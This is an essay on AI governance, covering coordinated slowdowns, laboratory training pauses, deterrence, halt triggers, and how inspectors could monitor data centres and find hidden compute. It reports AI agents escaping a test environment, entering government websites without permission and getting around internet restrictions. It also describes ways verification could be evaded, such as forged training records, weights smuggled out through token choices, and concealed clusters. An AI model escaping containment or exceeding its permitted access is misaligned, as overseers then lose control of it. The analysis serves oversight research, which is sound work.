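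An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei published a plan with the same goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders to confirm it. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, including to the way it trains models.
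2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He fears that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

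His November essay turns the plan into principles for a law. The law would let the government block unsafe models, and might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. If each generation had to help build the next and training took no time, that wait would allow four to six generations a year. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow 26. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objected that the proposed waits are too short, and said nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating", Common Dreams reported. These figures support his objection if each generation is a large improvement on the last.

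Companies have been reluctant to let outsiders in even at the first step. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new models at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz says the laboratories have not granted everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If a company that invited evaluators limits what they can see, an unwilling company or a foreign government will probably show them less.

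The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Restricting chips complicates the third step, because a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down under an arrangement meant to keep it behind.

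Critics in the United States distrust the plan because of who proposed it. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its head, proposed slowing the race. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI likes much of the November essay but says that Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have limited the government's power to block models. Other critics think the plan itself is too weak. Replying to an earlier essay by Amodei, Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argued that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its release.

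### What the laboratories' pauses show

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. No joint pause followed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's plan, but that Musk expected research to continue and thought companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

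Later that month OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. By then, its agents had entered government websites without permission and reached a public chatbot through a gap in their internet restrictions. On 1 December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident forced it, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to better protect its weights and improve alignment. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely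 more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic could presumably keep improving its existing models during the delay.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, since two rivals accepted real delays within four months. But the companies chose the length and scope of the delays themselves, and both went on announcing stronger models during the autumn.

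OpenAI's explanation supports the case for common rules. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the September pause hurt OpenAI competitively and that they had to decide on it without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They would rather never create superintelligence than lose control of it. Yet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that their statement of 30 November leaves open who would enforce any limits and what governments would do.

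### Deterrence and resilience

Some proposals do not need a common authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

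Deterrence needs no inspectors in private companies and bans no domestic research. But it requires spies to recognise a bid for dominance in time, and a government that is unsure may strike too early and start a war. Even if states advance side by side without provoking each other, one of them could still lose control of its AI by accident. A treaty could also lead to the use of force, but it would define violations in advance.

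Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means strengthening whatever AI might be used to attack. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters are a better place to stop fraud than the model. Under the same approach, software companies would fix flaws faster and DNA suppliers would screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would be worth having even if AI progress stopped. They offer much less protection against a system that can outthink everyone who maintains the defences.

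| Proposal | What it restricts | What an authority must be able to see | Whose freedom it affects | Which danger remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit (FRONTIER Act) | Developers' safety practices; a model itself only in an emergency | Safety plans, internal records, incident reports | A few large companies | Dangers that no verifier knows how to test for |
| Required shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act) | Use of a model after an incident | Incident reports and, after an order, the company's systems | Large providers and their customers | Harm before shutdown; copies out of reach |
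| Coordinated slowdown | The speed of development | Training methods and internal use of AI | Frontier companies and their staff | Superintelligence arrives later but still unsafe |
| Deterrence | A rival state's bid for dominance | Foreign projects, through espionage | Developers abroad, and bystanders if sabotage escalates | War; accidents in projects that provoke no attack |
| Resilience | Harmful uses, not development | Attacks and weak points in ordinary systems | Mainly firms that must meet security rules | A system that overcomes the defences |
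| Full ban (MIRI treaty) | Large training runs and restricted research | AI chips, what they compute, and research projects | AI researchers, chip owners and people who would benefit from stronger AI | Hidden work; abuse of the enforcement powers |

### Preparing a halt and choosing its trigger

Governments could also build the means of a halt now and leave them unused. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI call this capacity an "off switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Officials would register chips, train inspectors, pass the necessary laws and agree with other countries on what would trigger a halt. This would save time in a crisis, since the MIRI treaty allows 120 days just to find the large clusters and move them to declared sites. Until a halt, researchers could work freely. But a bad government could start using the inspection system for its own ends, which is Bostrom's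 worry about "turnkey totalitarianism".

The trigger is the hardest part to agree on. A compute threshold is easy to measure but goes out of date. Waiting for a disaster of a given size gives clear evidence, but MIRI fears that humanity would not recover from the first serious loss of control. A finding of "imminent" danger, as in the FRONTIER Act, depends on the judgement of officials who may be under pressure from companies or a president who opposes any slowdown.

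Altman and Brockman suggest thresholds of ability, based on perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text consists of *N* pieces and the model gives the piece that actually comes next a probability *p*ᵢ each time, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. But perplexity also depends on how a developer divides up the text. Suppose two models both give a whole passage a probability of 2⁻³⁰. If one divides it into 10 pieces and the other into 15, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predicted the passage equally well.

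OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and leave out the gains from letting a model reason step by step, InfoCom reports. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing the figure meant to trigger a halt. Using several triggers would be safer than using one but would also cause more false alarms, and each false alarm would make the next halt harder to defend.

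### Acting now or later

Supporters of an early ban say that waiting would restrict liberty more, because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Its use would be hard to police, because a model with 100 billion weights usually needs only about 200 gigabytes of memory to run, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640. At 40% of capacity, that server could in principle produce 16,000 tokens a second, enough for hundreds of agents at once, but it would need about ten years to train a model that requires 10²⁴ FLOP.

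The MIRI treaty would leave a server of this size unmonitored. If a thief copied the weights of a dangerous model, inspectors would have to look for the copy on thousands of small machines and tell it apart from harmless models doing ordinary work. They might have to read what users asked and what the models answered. An early limit on training would leave most of those users alone. This argument should persuade anyone who cares about privacy and expects a dangerous model, but not someone who thinks such a model will never exist.

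Opponents of an early ban argue that its losses are certain but its benefits are not. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died a few years before a cure for his illness arrived. If a ten-year halt delayed advances that would have saved a million lives a year, ten million people would die who could have been saved. In a world of eight billion people, the halt would save as many lives in expectation if it reduced extinction risk by 0.125 percentage points. If the advances would have saved 20 million lives a year, the halt would have to reduce the risk by 2.5 points to make up for the deaths.

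On the higher estimate, the supporter in the earlier calculation would still favour a ban because they expected it to remove 5 points of risk, but someone who expected it to remove half a point would not. The MIRI treaty also reduces the loss by allowing smaller, specialised medical models, though nobody knows how many cures would depend on general-purpose models.

Waiting would also give governments better evidence, but this helps only if clear warnings come before an irreversible failure and governments act on them. The attack on Hugging Face was such a warning, and by early December 2026 it had led to bills, a voluntary accord and several pauses, but no binding federal limit on training. Anyone who wants to postpone a ban until the danger is clearer has to explain why governments would respond faster to the next warning. The best answer so far is to write an agreed trigger for the ban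 into law beforehand.

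## How data centres would be monitored, and what inspectors would see

A legal trigger for a halt would be of little use if governments could not then tell what the world's AI chips were computing. A register of chips shows little more than who owns them. Checking what the chips compute can mean inspecting a company's model weights or the questions people ask a chatbot, so the loss of privacy depends heavily on the method.

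### From the factory to a declared site

Governments could track new AI chips because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposed AI agreements, points out bottlenecks besides TSMC's chip fabrication and ASML's lithography machines. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor.

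*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how officials could track chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough to train AI models efficiently. Cameras would film the key machines in each factory, so officials would know how many silicon wafers it processed. Many more plants can cut the wafers into chips and package them, so each shipment between plants would need secure transport. If a batch went missing, the last company to hold it would be responsible. An international directory would list every finished chip's permanent serial number and its owner, who would have to report any later sale or damage.

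Koopmanschap and Barten would also add a presumption against sending chips to anyone outside the agreement, and would halt production at any factory that officials could not monitor. They think this would be enough for new chips today, because nobody could build a frontier chip factory in secret. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to deal with.

A directory shows only where a chip is supposed to be. To check its location remotely, a trusted server can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into it and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the key is within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds. But a thief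 who extracted the key could answer from another machine near the server, and inspectors cannot tell from the reply what the chip computes.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips, mainly to China. As introduced, it would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad, starting within six months of the bill becoming law. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it has become law by then. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and a ban would need to track those too.

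Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal who is using it, because cloud companies rent out computing by the hour. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The department had not adopted the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Trump then revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the training reports, although the identity checks were based on an order from Trump's own first term. Of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include customer identification, while seven include a register of where chips are. Without customer identification, a developer could spread one project over several cloud companies under different names, and no single company would know how large it was.

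The treaty by Scher and colleagues would move every cluster above its size limit to a declared site, which would reduce the need for remote checks. They argue that remote checks are easy to evade when nobody knows where a chip is, because its owner could refuse to install the necessary software. At a declared site, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. If monitoring failed, the operator could cut the power to the whole building from a single point. None of the other seven proposals gathers chips like this.

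A list of such sites would also help an enemy choose targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, replies that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

### Inspectors, cameras and meters

At a declared site, inspectors would check that the chips matched the register and that nobody had added or removed any. Cameras and seals could do much of this between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on cameras to film stores and equipment and on seals to show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021, according to Shavit, who uses it as a model for monitoring AI.

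Computing is harder to inspect than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. A server can switch from answering questions to training a model without anyone touching it. An unbroken seal proves that the chips are still in place, but not what they computed. Theft is also harder to notice, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Scher cites them as a precedent for placing auditors inside AI companies. An inspector who works at a site every day gets to know its staff and routines, and so is more likely to notice an unexplained project. But the commission's inspectors work for the US government, while an inspector in an American data centre might report to China and could copy a leading model's weights onto a portable drive. In nuclear arms control, the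 host country's staff accompany foreign inspectors at all times to guard against this kind of risk, and AI inspectors would need at least as close an escort.

Watching a server reveals little, so inspectors would also use meters. Baker and colleagues suggest recording each chip's power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions, then comparing the readings with the work the operator declared. Hidden work might make declared jobs run suspiciously slowly, or make chips use more electricity than those jobs require.

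Such measurements are never exact. If inspectors can account for a site's computing only to within 5%, the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s could divert the equivalent of 500 chips without being noticed. At 40% of capacity, those chips would reach the MIRI treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 58 days. Baker and colleagues do not claim to catch runs this small. Their methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, but even 1,000 H100s running at the same rate for two months would perform about twice the computation the treaty allows.

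Inspectors could learn more from network taps, which copy the traffic passing between machines. They could compare a random sample of that traffic with the declared work to check for false declarations, but the traffic may include model weights and customers' text.

### Slow cables between groups of chips

Limiting the connections between chips would require much less information. Five of the eight proposals include such limits, which rely on training and inference moving different amounts of data.

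Suppose several groups of chips train a model with 100 billion weights by a simple method, in which they exchange a full set of updates after every step. At two bytes per weight, each exchange comes to 200 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds to transfer over a cable that carries 25 gigabits a second and about 27 minutes over one that carries one gigabit a second. If the training takes 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone last 74 days on the faster cable and five years on the slower one. A server that answers users at 16,000 tokens a second sends out only about half a megabit of text a second, or a two-thousandth of the slower cable's capacity.

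Confirming the speed of the cables may be the least intrusive check available, because inspectors do not have to see anything that passes through them. But the limit is fragile, because developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often. Reinforcement learning also weakens it, because a model trained this way spends much of the run producing attempts at a task, which is inference.

### Checking a training run without seeing the model

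Slow cables would also obstruct the medium-sized training runs that the MIRI treaty allows with approval. For those, inspectors would need to confirm that a declared run was what its developer claimed. Shavit's protocol does this in four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also stores a hash of the copy, which is a short string of characters computed from the data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
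2. The owner keeps a record of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order in which the model received them, and copies of the full weights from intervals during the run. Inspectors receive only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the owner must identify the run that produced it.
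4. The owner loads the full record into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the record matches the hashes, reruns parts of the training and tests whether the run obeyed the rules.

The snapshots have to come at random, because an owner who knew the time in advance could load harmless weights just before. The rerun is only partial because repeating everything would cost as much as the original training. The trusted cluster starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the next few steps with the recorded data, and compares its result W′ with the next saved set W. It accepts that part of the record if

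‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The allowance ε is needed because real hardware gives slightly different results each time it runs the same calculation.

Inspectors do not need to visit every chip, since a single one with an incriminating snapshot is enough. Let q be the share of an owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run, and v the chance that such a chip has recorded a snapshot of it. If inspectors check n chips, their chance of finding at least one snapshot is

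P = 1 − (1 − qv)ⁿ

Shavit assumes that a chip records one snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it about a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s uses 314 of them (0.314%) for a year on a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the run if they checked 771 chips during the year.

To catch a run of that size anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. The MIRI treaty would need roughly 2,300 inspectors for the same chance of detection, because a run at its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about a tenth as many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which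 would double that number. Gathering the chips into fewer sites would make each check quicker, but the treaty would still need a much larger inspectorate than Shavit had in mind.

If the protocol works, it protects trade secrets well, because inspectors see serial numbers, hashes and a verdict, while the data and weights enter only the trusted cluster. Its main unsolved problem is that an owner might forge a training record that leads to the right weights and passes the partial rerun, even though the real training used other data. When Shavit wrote, researchers had already defeated an early version of the rerun test, and he left the design of a provably secure one to future work.

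Some tricks have simple remedies. An owner might present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, but inspectors could require every run to start from random weights produced by a known formula. They could also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger would not know what to prepare for. But owners who failed a secret test by mistake would find it hard to defend themselves.

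The protocol also leaves out many older chips, which lack the secure firmware it needs. AI chips can also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips from the snapshots, and a dishonest owner would use those chips for forbidden work.

### Six layers of checks

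Baker and colleagues look for ways to combine several imperfect checks. They argue that inspectors must establish four things:

- The operator has described the declared work truthfully.
- The declared work complies with the rules.
- The known chips did no other work on a large scale.
- Nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

A cheat will choose whichever of these four points is easiest to get around, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build. The six layers are security features inside the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer would address all four points differently, so the system could still work if one failed. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology and could begin soon. Cheats will probably be able to evade the chip features, network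 taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips compute. One of them, Confidential Computing, lets two parties encrypt their data so that only a program both have approved can use it. A developer could supply a secret model, and an inspector could supply secret test questions. The chip would run the test and release only the result, with a digital signature to show that the approved program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technique for private safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

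Existing versions of these features are probably not secure enough to keep out a hostile state. Intel counted 55 weaknesses newly discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

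Separate devices outside the chip avoid that expense, and specialists can design them purely for security. But a device that can read a data centre's traffic could also be used to steal data. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple public design, take apart random samples to look for hidden parts, and physically limit how much data a device can send out. These precautions are sensible, though nobody has tested them between rival powers on this scale.

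Chips could also enforce the rules by running only with a licence. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a rival's or a critic's computers without entering the building. As a safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest either requiring several parties to agree before anyone withholds a licence, or having the chip owner's government issue the licences and let inspectors see them. The second option is much safer for liberty because it gives inspectors information without a veto.

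### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Shavit's trusted cluster and Confidential Computing both depend on hardware trusted by two governments that are suspicious of each other. That is hard to arrange because a factory can hide a flaw in a chip too deeply for later tests to find. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record a data centre's traffic without a processor that both governments trust.

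Every cable between the data centre and the outside world would run through a gateway. The gateway computes hashes of all incoming requests and outgoing answers, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original text. Later, inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching requests and answers to a sealed verification facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the result has the same hash. If enough of the traffic passes, inspectors can infer that the chips had little time left for undeclared work.

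The operator and the inspectors each supply some of the gateway's processors and check the other's. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so each side receives its own copy of the signal and cannot alter the other's. The operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are genuine.

The gateway must also stop the operator from sending out results hidden in the technical details of ordinary messages. It overwrites the adjustable fields in each message with random numbers, and it releases messages on a fixed schedule because the operator could otherwise encode information in the gaps between them. Neither side controls the random numbers, because each commits to a number before seeing the other's and the gateway combines the two.

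Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, so their results are calculations. They estimate that 3,200 random checks would give a 96% chance of detecting false reports if one record in a thousand were false. A year of stored traffic from a data centre with 100,000 chips would fill at most about 1.26 million terabytes. Hard drives to hold it would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

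The largest remaining leak is through the models' answers. Language models often choose among several plausible words, and tiny hardware differences prevent the verification facility from reproducing every choice exactly. A dishonest operator could exploit this to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable might close the gap, and some developers already use it. The design also assumes that data can't leave the building any other way, but a determined operator might send it by radio or through the power lines.

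Hashes alone do not guarantee privacy. If the gateway hashed each token separately, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and use the results to recover the text one token at a time. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, which makes guessing impractical.

The greater danger to privacy is the operator's archive. Inspectors would not hold it, but the operator would have to keep every prompt and answer, including medical questions and confidential business plans, for as long as the agreement required. Hackers would have a strong reason to steal the archive, as would police or intelligence agencies to ask for it. The design protects a company's secrets from foreign inspectors much better than it protects users from the company or their own government.

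### When inspectors would need to read the content

The methods described so far differ widely in what they expose:

| Method | What an inspector learns | Private material the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location check | Owner, serial number, approximate location | None beyond the register |
| Customer identification | Who rents computing, and how much | Identity documents and billing records |
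| Power and other sensors | Electricity use and how busy the chips are | None, unless the readings are very detailed |
| Slow cables | How the chips are connected | None |
| Network taps | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Traffic that may include weights and users' text |
| Shavit's protocol | Hashes and a verdict on the run | Weights and training data, inside the trusted cluster |
| Gateway fingerprinting | Hashes and the results of random checks | A stored copy of all prompts and answers |

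None of them requires a person to read what users write. That would probably change once models could do restricted research. A user could then ask a permitted model, running on permitted chips, to invent a better training method and write the code for it. There would be no forbidden training run, and the power use and traffic would look the same as for any other inference. Only the content of the request and the answer would reveal the violation.

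Scher therefore suggests applying classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to all prompts, answers and uses of software tools on monitored chips. AI companies already screen their services for prohibited uses, and he expects adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifier had examined everything would be much harder.

Scher would have software do the screening and pass only suspicious cases to people. How much privacy this preserves depends on the software's error rate. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve restricted research, and the classifier catches 90 of those but flags one innocent conversation in a thousand. The classifier would flag about 100,000 innocent conversations a day, roughly 1,100 for each violation it caught. A second automated check that cleared 99% of these would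 still leave about 1,000 innocent conversations a day for people to read.

A researcher could also disguise the work, perhaps by splitting a project into small programming tasks that each look harmless. To detect that, the classifier would have to connect one user's conversations over weeks or months, which is far more intrusive than judging each one alone. Scher thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems would meet fewer objections than monitoring of people. This suggests starting with the automated agents that AI companies use for their own research, because their working notes contain little personal information.

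Another option is to let chips run only approved models that cannot do restricted research. Inspectors would then only need to know which model was running and could ignore the conversations. Scher doubts that this is reliable yet, because nobody can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and copy protection for films and music, which uses similar technology, has a poor record. It would still be worth developing, since it is the only one of these options that would not require reading users' text.

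If screening cannot be avoided, cryptography could limit what it discloses. Confidential Computing could run an agreed classifier on encrypted conversations and release only the flagged ones. A cryptographic proof could show that the operator had run the classifier on every conversation in the fingerprinted record, without showing inspectors the text or relying on a secure chip. Shavit judged in 2023 that such proofs were far too slow for the largest training runs. Proving that a small classifier ran should be much easier, but a busy service would need a proof for every conversation.

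A perfect proof would show only that the agreed program had run. Somebody would still decide what the program looked for, and changing its list of forbidden subjects would let the same system search for political dissent. Scher recognises that governments could use these mechanisms for political repression. A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring the authority to publish the categories it screens for and by fixing a hash of the approved classifier, so that nobody could replace it unnoticed. Publishing the categories would also help people evade the classifier, so a government that expected such evasion to succeed would have a reason to keep them secret.

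## Whether hidden development could be found

Inspectors can only check sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping declared sites within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centres that the inspecting authority does not know about. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. As a last resort, governments can shut down a declared site or a chip factory, but they cannot shut down a building that nobody has identified.

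If controls on new chips worked perfectly, governments would have to do this search only once, for chips sold before the agreement began. But some of those chips have already gone missing. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

### What satellites and sales records can show

Data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts and uses rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove the heat. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual from above.

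An operator with 1,000 chips would more often use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes from one public test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

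Electricity records are of limited help in narrowing the search. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar amounts. A hundred H100 chips need only about 0.1 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than that, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers that draw about as much.

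Researchers can trace more chips through sales and company records than through satellite images. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip does not always show which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, or 62,500 clusters of 16.

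All these estimates rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide. If an owner is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would occupy 40,000 H100 chips for a year at 40% of capacity. A company that tried to match that run in secret would need a site four times as large as the smallest that satellites reliably find, though a determined state might still be able to hide one.

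### The gap between 10,000 chips and sixteen

The MIRI treaty's limit is sixteen H100-equivalents, so governments would have to find clusters far smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalents that satellites can reliably detect.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | What the site might resemble | How governments might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | A large industrial plant | Satellites, power lines, public records |
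| 10,000 | 3 days | A small building with a large cooling plant | Satellites, sales records |
| 1,000 | 29 days | A hospital or supermarket | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 290 days | A container or machine room | Compulsory reporting, sales records, undercover work |
| 16 | 5 years | Two servers in a laboratory | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, undercover work |

The times assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that capacity. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, and estimate that sixteen chips would take two years.

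They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. But they are themselves unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable allows one day to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest.

Yet the treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them. On the timetable, an honest government could be in breach for more than a year and a half, and a suspicious rival could not easily tell whether its search was slow or dishonest.

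Finding smaller clusters would also require more intrusive methods, because satellite images don't show what people are doing inside a building. To find clusters of sixteen to a hundred chips, officials would study sales records, question the technicians who install cooling equipment, watch the repair trade and pose as buyers or sellers of chips. They would mostly investigate university departments, start-ups and other small firms, because those are the most likely owners of clusters this size.

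Most homes would be below the limit, since few people own sixteen H100s. But Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight, and their definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other purposes. Sixteen H100s have about the same capacity as 48 to 160 ordinary PCs, and a university computer room or a gaming centre could hold that many. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse consumer hardware, so a rule that covered it would be even harder to enforce than they suggest.

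Algorithmic progress would make hidden development harder to find. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as MIRI assumes, then in slightly under six years a model that now requires a site visible to satellites would need only a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor.

### Experiments that need few chips

Research can require much less hardware than a forbidden training run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. About half would still have been possible under either a limit of eight H100 chips or a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

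The transformer took little computing power to develop. Its inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. All the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so one H100 running at 40% of capacity could repeat them in about 28 hours.

A quarter of the improvements took very little computation to develop, because they produced the same results as older methods more efficiently. Some still needed many chips at once. For example, developing ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, took hardware equal to about fifty H100s.

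Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of closed laboratories, so the research took more compute than he counted. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully. The hardware used to develop an innovation was also roughly doubling every year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, and a limit on hardware would slow research much more than in the past.

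Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves, and governments would probably have to combine them with other measures, such as laws. This supports the case that he and his colleagues at MIRI make for a research ban, but it also helps opponents, who can say that nobody could enforce one. Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable". A government trying to stop early experiments would have to watch people instead of machines, though hidden researchers would still need more chips to learn which of their ideas work at scale.

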